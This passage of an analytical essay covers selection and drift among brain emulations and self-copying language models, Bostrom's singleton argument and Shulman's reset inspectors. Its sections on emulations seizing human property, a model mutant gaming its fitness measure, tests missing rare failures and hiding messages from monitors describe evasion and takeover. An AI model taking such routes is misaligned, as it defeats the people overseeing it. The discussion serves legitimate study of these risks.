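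Hanson expects distance to fragment the universe into many local cultures. If a reply from a distant galaxy takes a billion years and musical fashions change every ten years, the two places can't share a fashion. Military power might fragment too, if long journeys mean that defence takes far fewer resources than attack. He thinks our distant descendants would resemble our forager ancestors in having many separate cultures and living in a world that changes very slowly.

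He makes an exception for a future in which governments strictly regulate reproduction everywhere. He also limits the claim about adaptation to the stable parts of the environment, and rivals may never be stable. For example, a parasite can keep its host evolving forever, even in a constant climate.

Hanson tentatively expects the era of emulations to be a step in this direction, with lower incomes, better-adapted behaviour and more fragmented cultures. But an economy that doubles every month is far from one in which innovation has ended, so the long-run argument is poor evidence about how well adapted emulations would be during an era of a year or two.

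### The first few dozen people

Some traits could become common at the start without being adaptations. Hanson suggests that copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs because of their lead in experience, cost and reputation.

Suppose each copy of an established lawyer earns $120 a month, and a newly scanned lawyer does 5 per cent more work. Each copy of the new lawyer could then earn $6 a month more. If scanning and training her cost $10 million, a thousand copies would take almost 139 years to earn that back, while a million copies would take less than two months. She therefore has to win a huge market quickly, but clients have no record of her work. An investor who trusted her test results might still pay for a million copies at once. The established lawyer's early lead is therefore most secure when scanning is expensive, tests are unreliable and the market is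 small.

If the lead holds, the founders' irrelevant traits last along with their useful ones. Biologists call this a founder effect, and it is common on islands colonised by a few animals. Suppose one suitable candidate in a hundred can't bear to throw anything away. A group of 30 founders will have nobody like this about three times in four. If one founder has the trait, it starts in more than 3 per cent of clans. If that founder's clan then wins the market in contract law, nearly every contract lawyer will have the trait.

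Someone who studied these lawyers later might conclude that hoarding helps with contracts. To test this, they would need to compare the clan with equally skilled lawyers who don't hoard, and there might be none in the trade. If hoarding cost the clan enough money to outweigh its early lead, newly scanned people could eventually displace it.

### How strong is chance?

Random drift continues after the founding. Population geneticists usually start with the Wright-Fisher model, in which N new units replace N old ones each round. Each new unit copies an old one drawn at random, so some old units leave several copies and others leave none.

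Let D be the diversity of the population, measured as the chance that two units belong to different types. Two new units copy the same old one with probability 1/N, and then they must be alike. Diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N in each round, and after t rounds it is

D(t) = D(0) × (1 − 1/N)ᵗ.

Drift halves a population's diversity in about 0.69N rounds, where N is the number of units and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. That is about 690 rounds for 1,000 units and 34 for 50. This happens even when all types are equally fit, in which case each type's chance of taking over the whole population equals its starting share.

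Now suppose one unit belongs to a new type that leaves a fraction s more copies than the others. The geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard approximation gives its chance of taking over as

(1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ).

| Advantage of the new type | Chance of taking over among 50 units | Chance of taking over among 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
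| 10% | 18% | 18% |

Selection outweighs chance roughly when a type's advantage, s, is greater than 1/N, where N is the number of units. That threshold is 2 per cent for 50 units and 0.1 per cent for 1,000. A 1 per cent advantage therefore makes little difference among 50 units, but among 1,000 it makes a type about 20 times as likely to take over as one with no advantage. Even a type with a 10 per cent advantage usually disappears if it starts as a single unit, which has about a one-in-three chance of leaving no copies in the first round alone.

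Chance can matter even among the many billions, perhaps trillions, of emulations Hanson expected, because N is the number of independent copying decisions, not the number of emulations. If a firm decides each morning which saved state to start a million times, its million workers count as one unit, because a single decision can replace them all. A trillion emulations whose saved states were chosen by 50 equally large firms would drift like a population of 50. Hanson noted that families of copies might also centralise their copying decisions to keep prices up.

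N would be even smaller if the firms differed in size. Suppose one firm runs half of all emulations and 50 others split the rest equally. Two emulations picked at random then have the same employer about one time in four, so N is about 4. By contrast, a clan whose 10,000 members each decide for themselves contributes up to 10,000 units, though fewer if the same events help or hurt them all, for instance because clients judge every member by the worst one.

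With 50 units and one round a month, two years of drift would remove 38 per cent of the diversity. With 1,000 units it would remove about 2 per cent. If 50 firms chose new saved states every day, diversity would halve in five weeks.

Real firms would try to pick the best worker rather than choose at random. This protects useful skills but not traits unrelated to work. Copying duplicates the whole mind, so a taste for opera becomes more or less common depending on the skills of the minds that have it. A dozen harmless tastes could disappear in a single round if copies of one excellent lawyer replaced everyone who had them. Strong selection for skill can therefore remove variety in other traits faster than the formula predicts.

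### Cultural drift

Hanson has more recently written about "cultural drift", which he considers a serious danger for humanity today. He uses the term for changes that have causes, rather than for chance in sampling, but the causes may have little to do with whether a culture that adopts the new norm will last. For example, norms can change because activists campaign, because people imitate those with high status, or because the young want to differ from the old.

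He argues that selection among cultures used to correct such changes. There were many small peasant cultures, and famine, disease or conquest destroyed some while others copied their successful neighbours. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures, they seldom die out, conditions change faster, and people alter their norms more readily, so bad changes accumulate. His main example is again low fertility, which he here treats as a fault in shared norms as well as in individual desires.

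The small number of cultures matters for much the same reason as a small number of copying decisions. Both leave little variety to select from, and one mistake can affect nearly everybody. Some readers of Overcoming Bias have made a similar case for diversity. One argued that variety is the best protection in a world nobody can fully predict, and worried that technology is pushing people towards a single culture.

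Hanson expects norms among emulations to change at our pace, adjusted for their speed. At a thousand times human speed, a century of such change would take about five weeks. He also expects stronger selection among emulations, which is plausible where norms affect profits and firms can fail. If new teams copied failed firms' methods less often than those of surviving firms, useful norms would spread even if nobody understood why they worked. A norm about how to treat retired spurs might not affect any firm's profits, and competition would then do little to keep it from drifting.

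### Language models that copy themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) lets us observe adaptation and drift in the same copied program. Hintze built tiny language models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. When prompted, each model writes a string of text that serves as its genome. The experimental software runs this text as a program, which trains a new model to write the same text. A model sometimes writes a wrong character, and these errors are the mutations.

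In one experiment, 100 models each had the same amount of computing, and those that needed less of it for training could produce more offspring. The ancestor was designed to copy itself poorly, and only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations the figure was 92 per cent. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, and every working model in the last generation carried both.

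An earlier version of the experiment chose parents by how little training they needed, without checking whether their offspring worked. The fittest type by that measure was a mutant that barely trained its model, and it took 99 of the 100 places as parents in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. An operator who paid for the fastest contract review without checking the results could make a similar mistake, though clients would probably complain before the clan died out.

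Hintze then followed three lineages whose genomes carried extra content. At each step a few offspring competed, and the lineage continued from one of them.

| Extra content | Did selection act on it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A controller for a game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones | Yes | Its score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps |
| 100 questions with answers | No | 26 had mutated after 300 steps, and the model answered 84 correctly |
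| A short story | No | It lost its title and many words, and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes |

The block-catching controller adapted because selection kept the offspring that played best. Selection in this lineage did not depend on the resources used in copying, so an early mutation that doubled them did not affect the lineage's success. In the other two lineages, selection favored copying that was accurate and used few resources, so a garbled fact did no harm.

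The story's decline was only partly drift. Two deletions shortened it, so every later copy took fewer resources to make, which was an advantage in that lineage. Each of these lineages had only one member at a time, so any harmless error in the chosen offspring was immediately shared by the whole lineage. In a large population, other versions would have survived for a while.

Emulations have no equivalent of miscopied characters, because operators can check a file before running it. Similar drift could still occur over a long chain of new snapshots. If a firm always takes the next snapshot from the copy of Ruth who reads contracts best, it preserves that skill, but her sense of humour and her affection for her sister can change with whatever happens to each successive copy.

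In another set of experiments, the inherited material was the model's parameters, which the program copied and randomly altered. The experiments used 400 populations of 100 models, with four mutation rates. The populations improved slightly at the block game and then stalled at about 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated, but 12 survived because mutation had stopped. In all 12, the same two-character error had turned the instruction that altered the parameters into a comment, which the computer ignores. Models with this error took over because none of their offspring were broken mutants, although they could no longer adapt.

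A firm that restarts the same Ruth every morning has also stopped heritable change. It avoids paying for failed training, so it may beat rivals that experiment more while the market is stable. When the market changes, it will have no new variants to select from. Unlike the 12 frozen populations, though, the firm can choose to resume training.

### Would owners be breeders?

An owner who chooses which Ruth to copy seems to be doing what dog breeders do. In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued with the philosopher Maarten Boudry about whether this kind of human control makes evolution safer. They were discussing AI systems that can evolve, but the question also applies to owned emulations.

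Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Simon Friederich had made much the same distinction in *The Selfish Machine*, comparing domesticated systems with ones that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Both groups accept that breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions for selection, but they disagree about how reassuring breeding is.

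Boudry thinks that domestication favours whatever the breeders want, which is usually obedience. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he considers the objection that a market with many users looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. He replies that thousands of separate breeders produced our dogs and crops, often without a plan, and that their different tastes led to many different breeds.

Competing firms have less freedom than poodle breeders to choose which traits to preserve. If ten firms copy gentle emulated lawyers and an eleventh copies cheaper ones, the eleventh may take their clients. Each owner decides which lawyers to copy but can't control which firms survive. After enough bankruptcies, the only firms left may be those that copied the cheapest lawyers, whatever most owners originally wanted. Owners would have more choice if they had a protected market or clients willing to pay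 for gentleness.

Breeders also have to judge by outward behaviour, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn in *Reply to Boudry* that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But rare failures matter more when an emulation is copied many times. If an emulation does something disastrous on one day in 10,000, testing a thousand copies for a day would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, yet a million copies would do it about 100 times a day.

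Emulations could also partly own themselves. An essay published by Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction, and counts house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam freely. Hanson's contract lawyer, who borrows money and decides whether to make a copy of herself, has more control over her reproduction than a cat does. Lenders and clients influence her decision, but none of them is breeding her for a purpose.

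Boudry's most reassuring argument does not apply to emulations. He says a desire for self-preservation or dominance doesn't come with intelligence; someone must either program it or allow thousands of generations of blind selection to produce it. Humans have already been through that selection. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still behave much like pets because their ancestors were domesticated, whereas wolves were never under human control. Newly scanned people would be more like the wolves. Owners could look for the most docile volunteers, as Caplan expects, but even those volunteers would have the fears and ambitions that natural selection gave to people.

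## Who benefits in the long run

Selection could make an emulation numerous without giving its copies good lives. Domestication has made the chicken the most numerous bird in the world, but few people would want to be a hen in a crowded shed.

### What selection preserves

Elisabeth Lloyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on units of selection, separates the question of who benefits from the question of what counts as a replicator or interactor. In one sense, the beneficiary is whatever lasts in the long run because of selection. That could be a species or a lineage, but Dawkins chose the replicators. He also required a beneficiary to start the chain of causes that leads to its own success, not merely gain from the process. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) describes this "gene's eye view", on which genes, not organisms, are the true beneficiaries of evolution.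 A deer with fast legs dies within a few years, but the genes that helped build those legs can last for thousands of generations.

This kind of benefit has nothing to do with welfare, since genes have no experiences. Suppose Ruth's training leaves her unable to rest without feeling sick with worry. She checks 5 per cent more contracts as a result, so a firm starts a million copies from her saved state. The worry spreads because of its effects, which makes it a beneficiary in Dawkins's sense, but all million Ruths would be happier without it. Meanwhile the first bookkeeper retires on her savings and enjoys a long life at a slow speed, but she never makes another copy, so she adds nothing to later generations.

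Theft could widen the gap between a lineage's reproductive success and its welfare. Hanson warned in his 1994 essay that pirates who stole one copy of an emulation might secretly run millions more and torture them to make them work. The victim's lineage would be very successful if judged by numbers alone. Bostrom similarly argues that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

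### Who would gain from the extra wealth

Hanson argued that emulations would reduce the value of ordinary people's ability to work but raise the total value of all capital, in which he included land, company shares and everyone's earning power. The increase could still be large enough to make almost everybody richer.

He imagined biological humans who all divide their wealth among types of capital in similar proportions and own shares in firms that lend to emulations. If a large enough part of emulations' wages goes to repaying loans, most of these people gain even though they can no longer earn much themselves.

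A biological bookkeeper might have $100,000 invested and future wages worth $600,000 today. If those wages lose 95 per cent of their value and her investments grow tenfold, her wealth rises from $700,000 to $1.03 million. The wealth of a colleague with the same wages but only $5,000 invested drops from $605,000 to $80,000. Any bookkeeper with the same wages and less than about $63,000 invested would end up poorer.

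Hanson recognised that many people might hold the wrong assets, for instance because tax laws encourage families to put most of their savings into a house. He suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds, though he expected some to decline and later demand that politicians fix their mistake. The exchanges would have to happen early, because nobody would pay much for a bookkeeper's future wages once emulated bookkeepers were about to arrive.

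Lenders would gain more directly if the law let them enforce their loans and they avoided lending to emulations whom falling wages would soon put out of work. But clans might not need outside lenders for long. Hanson noted that the original could pay for her own copy, and a clan that reinvested its profits could eventually buy all its own hardware. Biological humans would then stop receiving a share of emulations' earnings through loan repayments. Selection makes this more likely because it favours lineages that earn high long-term returns.

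People whose emulations are rarely copied could live very well, since an emulation who costs $100 a month to run needs little income. Hanson wrote that someone who uploaded but resisted copying could become effectively immortal, and he advised such people to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Members of much-copied clans would each be poor. Hanson didn't think this would be bad from their own point of view, because by choosing to copy themselves they show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. He compared them to parents who give up a life of leisure to have children. But parents make much of the sacrifice themselves, whereas the contract lawyer keeps everything she has and her copy starts without it. Unlike a child, though, the copy at least remembers agreeing to this.

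### Who counts as poor

The promise of investment income did not reassure Hughes. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), which reproduces their emails, he wrote that he owned mutual funds himself but still felt that unaccountable elites controlled his future. He urged Hanson to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day, and asked whether Hanson wanted everyone in the world to be given shares. Hanson answered that his scenario was consistent with either high or low concentration of ownership. That is true of his essay, but it also supports Hughes's complaint, because a forecast of rising total wealth doesn't establish who will own it.

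Hughes wanted to transfer wealth from rich to poor. Hanson repeatedly asked him which poor he meant. People could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied many times or few, which makes eight classes. The table uses invented monthly incomes to show why the answer matters, assuming that a biological human needs $1,000 a month to live and an emulation needs $100.

| | Individuals | Income of each | Income per original person | Income of each, relative to subsistence |
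|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much-copied clan | 1,000,000 | $110 | $110 million | 1.1 times |
| Rarely copied person | 10 | $500 | $5,000 | 5 times |
| Human with investments | 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 4 times |
| Human without investments | 1 | $300 | $300 | 0.3 times |

Which group counts as the richest depends on how a government compares incomes. If it compared individuals, it might take money from a human who can't afford food and give it to an emulation who is getting by. If it combined the incomes of everyone copied from the same original person, it might tax a million copies as though they were one multimillionaire.

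Hughes first replied that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", but later agreed that how to count a clan was a serious problem. Hanson was inclined to count copies separately because they would soon become different people, though he thought nobody should be very confident about it. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, proposed treating each clan as a single "citizen unit" with a guaranteed income and freedom to run its own affairs. Another participant objected that this might leave members with no protection from one another. Counted as one unit, Ruth's clan could be rich and secure even if most of its members were miserable.

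Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about how to weigh the interests of people who don't exist yet. Hanson thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he saw it as a drawback of higher wages if they prevented vast numbers of emulations from existing. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights. He asked whether Hanson accepted what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. If we could measure welfare in units, a million Ruths with 1 unit each would have more total welfare than 10,000 Ruths with 50 each. Hanson said the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

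Because emulations are cheap to run, copies could have a strong claim on other people's money. In the example, $1,000 a month supports either one biological human or ten Ruths. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds whose claims to resources might be stronger than any human's, partly because mass-produced minds could gain so much collectively. McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book, thought most of its emulations were too comfortable to deserve charity for being poor, but he took more seriously the argument that a donation could increase the number of happy emulations.

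### Whether humans would keep their property

All these gains depend on people keeping what they own. Hanson expects biological humans to resemble today's retirees, who live on their investments and are seldom robbed by the young. Stealing from humans would endanger a legal and financial system that emulations also rely on. In his 1994 essay, he asked why short people don't kill all the tall people, and answered that they have tall friends and would have to worry about which group was next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted emulations to be as integrated into society as possible.

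His book makes integration sound difficult, because its humans live far from the emulations' cities. The difference in speed would be another obstacle. To an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, an hour's lunch with a human friend would feel like six weeks.

Caplan argued on Econlib that humans who owned most of the world's wealth would hardly be "marginalized", as Hanson calls them, but that they might not keep it for long. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 per cent per calendar year. This implies about 100 generations a year. If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 30 subjective years, there would be 33 generations a year, and the risk would be 15 per cent over one year or 28 per cent over two.

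The calculation also treats each generation's decision as independent of earlier ones. Laws that had survived fifty generations might be safer than new ones, or the danger might grow over time. In a later Econlib post, Caplan writes that if emulations were psychologically like humans, the danger would grow, because they would soon develop a separate identity and have little reason to respect a small group that owned most of the wealth and no longer contributed any work. He thinks this would not happen if firms copied docile people, as he expects them to.

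### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom describes two possible outcomes for eudaemonic agents, minds that remain conscious and still do things they enjoy for their own sake. They could lose their resources to fitter competitors and die out, or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

The second outcome can happen even to people who are growing richer. Suppose the economy doubles every month, but a family of biological humans spends enough of its returns that its wealth doubles only every two months. After a year the family is 64 times richer, while the economy is 4,096 times larger. Without any theft, the family's share of the world's wealth has fallen to 1/64 of what it was.

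Bostrom still calls this outcome a disaster because the resources could have been put to better use. He compares the fitter competitors to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter. Strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already owned, but most of the universe has no owner yet, and more efficient competitors would probably reach it first.

Bostrom, too, accepts that a shrinking share isn't always a loss, because other kinds of agent could be beneficial on balance if they increased total resources enough. If eudaemonic agents go from owning all of 100 units of resources to owning a tenth of 5,000, they end up with 500, five times as many. But if they could eventually have had 2,000 units without the competitors, they have missed out on 1,500.

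How much it matters if some societies are never built depends partly on whether it is good to create more happy people. Hanson and Bostrom both give weight to lives that might never exist, but Hanson expects most of the competitors to have good lives too, while Bostrom fears that they might not. Someone who shares Hughes's view that only existing people have rights has less reason to regret the unbuilt societies, as long as everyone alive keeps enough to live well.

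Bostrom also doubts that the eudaemonic agents' position would be stable. Their competitors might rob them openly or influence governments to pass unfair laws. Their values might also change without outside interference. If each year 1 per cent of the remaining eudaemonic agents lost interest in everything but growth, and nobody changed in the other direction, about 63 per cent would have changed after a century.

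### Whether contentment shows that a life is good

Hanson is optimistic about the competitors because he thinks most emulations would find their lives worth living. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, he says that besides being free of hunger and pain, they would usually have mentally challenging work, could have excellent entertainment, and could retire when they were no longer competitive. Since most emulations would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the low status it does in a rich society. In *Superintelligence 18* he adds that earning a low wage is not like being a slave.

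One person argued that emulations who cared about comfort would lose out to those who thought only about their jobs. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether emulations could still enjoy them. Hanson also reassures readers that subsistence incomes have been normal for almost all animals and most humans in history. Caplan points out that no parent would be comforted to hear this about their child's future.

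Selection favours people who agree to be copied at low wages, so the theory predicts a population of contented emulations. They might therefore say they were happy whether their lives were good or bad.

Suppose ten scanned people in a thousand accept a hard life. Five enjoy the work, and the other five are driven by worry but insist that they wouldn't live any other way. Every copy comes from one of these ten, so every copy endorses its life, but only half have good lives. If the worriers also leave 10 per cent more copies per round, they will make up 91 per cent of the population after 24 rounds, and every copy will still endorse its life.

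In Hanson's defence, selection can change who exists as well as what people say. Someone who loves reading contracts has a better life as a contract lawyer than someone who hates it, and a firm that copies her for that reason makes more people who are happy in their work. Our attachment to life also comes from natural selection. If that origin made an endorsement of life worthless, we would have no right to trust our feeling that life is worth living. It would be odd to tell a cheerful Ruth, who remembers other ways of living and has thought carefully about the matter, that she was wrong about her life.

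The best answer to this is that selection rewards willingness and output, and enjoyment is only one way of producing them. Fear of ending, compulsion or an inability to imagine anything else could also produce them. People with addictions, for example, can want something intensely and hardly enjoy it. Humans have inherited painful feelings of this kind too, so the fact that our contentment evolved does not show that all evolved contentment is trustworthy. Even sincere contentment might not be enough, because if friendship, love and play are valuable in themselves, a cheerful worker who has lost all interest in them is missing something even if she doesn't mind.

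In *Ems Like Alters?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people's morals change under competitive pressure. Farming repelled hunters and industry repelled farmers, but the groups that adopted each new way of life did so well that they converted or displaced the rest. He also observes that people with ordinary personalities have accepted genocide, mass slavery and the killing of the unproductive elderly. If competition can make people accept all that, a society's approval of how its emulations live is weak evidence that they live well.

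Better evidence would come from emulations who could refuse the work without losing anything. An operator could give a thousand working Ruths enough money to retire comfortably and see how many went back to reading contracts. Some might go back out of worry, so it would help to see how they spent their free time and whether they were calmer after a month away. The operator could also restart Ruth from her first saved state, which predates the selection, and let her try the job. She might dislike it only because it was unfamiliar, but a large gap between her opinion and her successors' would need explaining.

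None of these tests could settle whether contentment without play or friendship is enough for a good life. Hanson seems to accept that reasonable people may remain unconvinced. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, he writes that if readers study such descendants closely and still want to disown them, he "cannot confidently say" they are wrong.

### Wealth that nobody enjoys

In Bostrom's scenario of outsourced minds, selection could replace every emulation with modules that have no consciousness. The economy could still grow, and some of its systems might be far more intricate than a human brain. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society" because it would contain nobody who could be content or whose welfare mattered.

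The limiting case requires unconscious workers and the disappearance of conscious owners, who might be robbed, change their values or replace themselves piece by piece. If biological humans or conscious emulations still owned the modules and spent the profits, they would benefit much as people now benefit from machines. Ruth's clan might leave behind a company that went on winning contracts, buying hardware and copying its best modules. Those modules would be beneficiaries in Dawkins's sense, but the company's wealth could double every month with no conscious owner left to spend it.

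## Whether selection can be stopped or steered

A clan that did not want to leave behind a company of unconscious modules could refuse to rent any, but this alone would achieve little, because other clans would use modules and win its contracts. Bostrom concludes that people would have to act together. He considers two ways to do this, preventing the minds that outcompete eudaemonic agents from arising and changing the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents thrive.

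Bostrom thinks prevention would fail. Even perfectly copied minds go on changing, and some people alive today would probably copy themselves as fast as they could. He sees no practical and ethical way to make those people disappear, and missing even a few could be enough for prevention to fail. If one emulation in 100,000 got through the screening and her copies doubled in number every month, while everyone else's doubled every two months, her copies would make up half the population in less than three years. Bostrom would still use prevention in a supporting role where it takes few resources and the harm is clear, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

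### Taxes, subsidies and trusted copies

A government could change which minds are fit without favouring eudaemonic agents in every trade. Machines without feelings could be useful to these agents, as other species are useful to us. Bostrom worries only about competitors that reduce the total room for eudaemonic agents.

A government could ban renting outside modules, but the economy would lose all the savings they bring. Bostrom thinks it would be more efficient to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. The table gives invented monthly costs for two trades and a tax of $20.

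| Trade | Complete emulation | With rented modules | With rented modules and the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading contracts | $100 | $83 | $103 |
| Keeping accounts | $100 | $40 | $60 |

Under the tax, firms would use rented modules to keep accounts and complete Ruths to read contracts, which would waste $17 a month for each contract reader. A ban would also waste $60 a month for each bookkeeper, and it would raise no money for subsidies.

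Somebody would have to decide which minds deserve the subsidy. If the government pays every emulation that spends an hour a day on music, selection will favour the cheapest mind that spends the hour, whether or not it enjoys the music. Similarly, Avida programs evolved to be just generous enough to qualify for help. An inspector who could examine a mind directly might do better, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, the quality Bostrom most wants to protect.

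Governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy their money sooner, and they could likewise leave people who value play to pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough. Two of them, theft by stronger competitors and gradual changes in eudaemonic agents' own values, came up in the discussion of who benefits. He adds that either side could steal from the other, but that the more productive side would probably take more.

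His third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, something everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a million people would each give $50 to be sure that such minds still exist in a thousand years, and a conservation fund would cost $10 million. If everyone pays $10, everyone is better off by $40. But one person who keeps her $10 hardly changes the outcome, so they may all keep their money and leave the fund with nothing. This is a good argument about the distant future, but it matters less for play today, since people who enjoy playing have their own reasons to pay for it.

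Bostrom tentatively suggests "safety pacts" to address the problem of changing values. Before installing a new ability, a person gives people she trusts the power to remove it if they believe it has changed her in a way she wouldn't have approved of beforehand. An emulation could give this power to a copy of herself, with a fixed period in which to decide.

The overseer might notice within a week that the altered Ruth has stopped calling her sister, but a slow loss of interest in friends could take years to show. A longer trial catches more of these changes, but it also delays the clan in copying the improved Ruth while rivals without pacts go ahead, so a pact can keep a lineage's values stable without helping it compete.

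### The argument for a singleton

Suppose one country taxes outsourcing and its neighbour does not. The neighbour's firms have lower costs, so its economy grows faster, and it may eventually be able to dominate the first country. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and it would favour those that put output first. Bostrom adds that a country might foresee this and drop the tax before falling far behind.

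He infers that only a "singleton" could control evolution. This is his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Because it would have no rivals, it could survive giving up some output. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It would also have to keep any group inside it from becoming strong enough to overthrow its constitution.

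Bostrom thinks a war between shifting alliances might produce a singleton anyway, if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to one side. Some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance and be safe forever. He would prefer to reach the same result without a war.

How quickly a country falls behind depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and the one without the tax doubles its output every month. The table shows the taxed country's share of their combined output if the tax slightly lowers its growth rate.

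| Growth rate lower by | Share after 2 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.6% | 46% |
| 1% | 46% | 16% |
| 10% | 16% | less than 0.00001% |

If steering lowered growth by 1 per cent, a country could continue it throughout Hanson's era of a year or two and still be almost as large as its rival. A policy that cut output by 10 per cent once, without slowing later growth, would permanently leave the country with 47 per cent of the two countries' combined output. Shulman argues that patient settlers can postpone their other aims and lose almost nothing. This suggests that some kinds of steering could reduce output very little, or even be unnecessary, though a ban on ending spurs would reduce it far more.

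Even a one-time setback can matter if growth keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers this effect in countries where AI can do human work, and copied emulations might have a similar effect. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth accelerates, the leader pulls away. Suppose a country's output is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date in months and T is a date at which output would become infinite. Real growth must slow down before then. If steering puts one country a month behind another, its rival is 8 per cent larger 12 months before the rival's T, twice as large one month before, and 11 times as large three days before. The essay argues that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, but only if it tried hard.

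A country can also fall behind without being conquered if defence is much easier than attack. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers on the continents but for a long time lacked the ships to reach such islands. A society of emulations that could defend itself easily might keep its music and long holidays while its neighbours grew.

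Bostrom's conclusion doesn't hold in such a world if the aim is only for eudaemonic agents to survive. It is stronger if the aim is for them to have a large share of all resources, since defence protects only what a society already owns. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. A society would then have to keep up with the others until everything had an owner, after which it could stop competing.

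### Inspectors copied from one file

Countries might also control selection by agreement, without a world government. Assadi points to the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who stopped overfishing in the 1970s by dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and policed the system themselves. Agreements between countries are harder to enforce because each side may have information it can't safely reveal, and neither can easily commit to keeping its word.

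Shulman proposes a way for emulations to overcome both problems. If two countries that distrust each other agree to ban dangerous experiments on emulated minds, each can staff joint inspection teams with copies of an emulation whose loyalty it has tested. The teams run inside a program that protects them from tampering, and anyone can read its code. They watch the same sensor feeds and test the citizens of both countries for violations, and each member can alert the world independently. Their communications must be short and public so that nobody can hide secret messages in them.

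The operators regularly return the teams to their saved states. This keeps the inspectors loyal, and it makes an inspector who has seen a military secret forget it before she can use it against the country she inspected. If more and more countries joined such a system, it could become a singleton.

Both sides must be able to trust the program, which is hard to ensure. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers competed to write nuclear inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Resets could also hide a treaty violation carried out in small steps over a year, because each team may see only one harmless step. The teams could keep records, but these might contain the secrets that the resets are supposed to erase.

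Inspection could also be expensive. Shulman imagines a government running as many as one such official for every resident. If an inspector costs as much to run as the person she watches, this would double the cost of running the population, while one inspector for every hundred residents would add only 1 per cent. A singleton could afford the doubling, but a country with fast-growing rivals probably couldn't.

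Enforcement would be harder still across interstellar distances. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass this desire on, with stricter checks as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. This condition isn't quite strong enough. If pₙ is the chance that some colony defects in generation n, the chance that none ever does is

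(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

which stays above zero only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. If the risk starts at one in a thousand and halves in each generation, the total risk is about 0.2 per cent. If it falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it approaches zero, but somebody is certain to defect eventually. And if the number of colonies doubles in each generation, the risk per colony must fall by more than half each time. Loyal neighbours might still contain a single rebel colony.

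### The danger of a permanent tyranny

Shulman warns that officials copied from a saved emulation could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Forethought gives the hypothetical example that if Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him. The usual ways tyrannies end, such as the ruler's death or a mutiny, would no longer have applied.

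A regime might not need such power from the start. According to Forethought, a world government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. If it could also choose the values of new citizens, it might hardly need to watch them. Visitors to such a country would find contented people, as they would in a clan that selection had shaped to love its work.

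In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that the rulers and subjects of a worldwide totalitarian state would have no free countries to compare it with. The state could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, so it could avoid all change.

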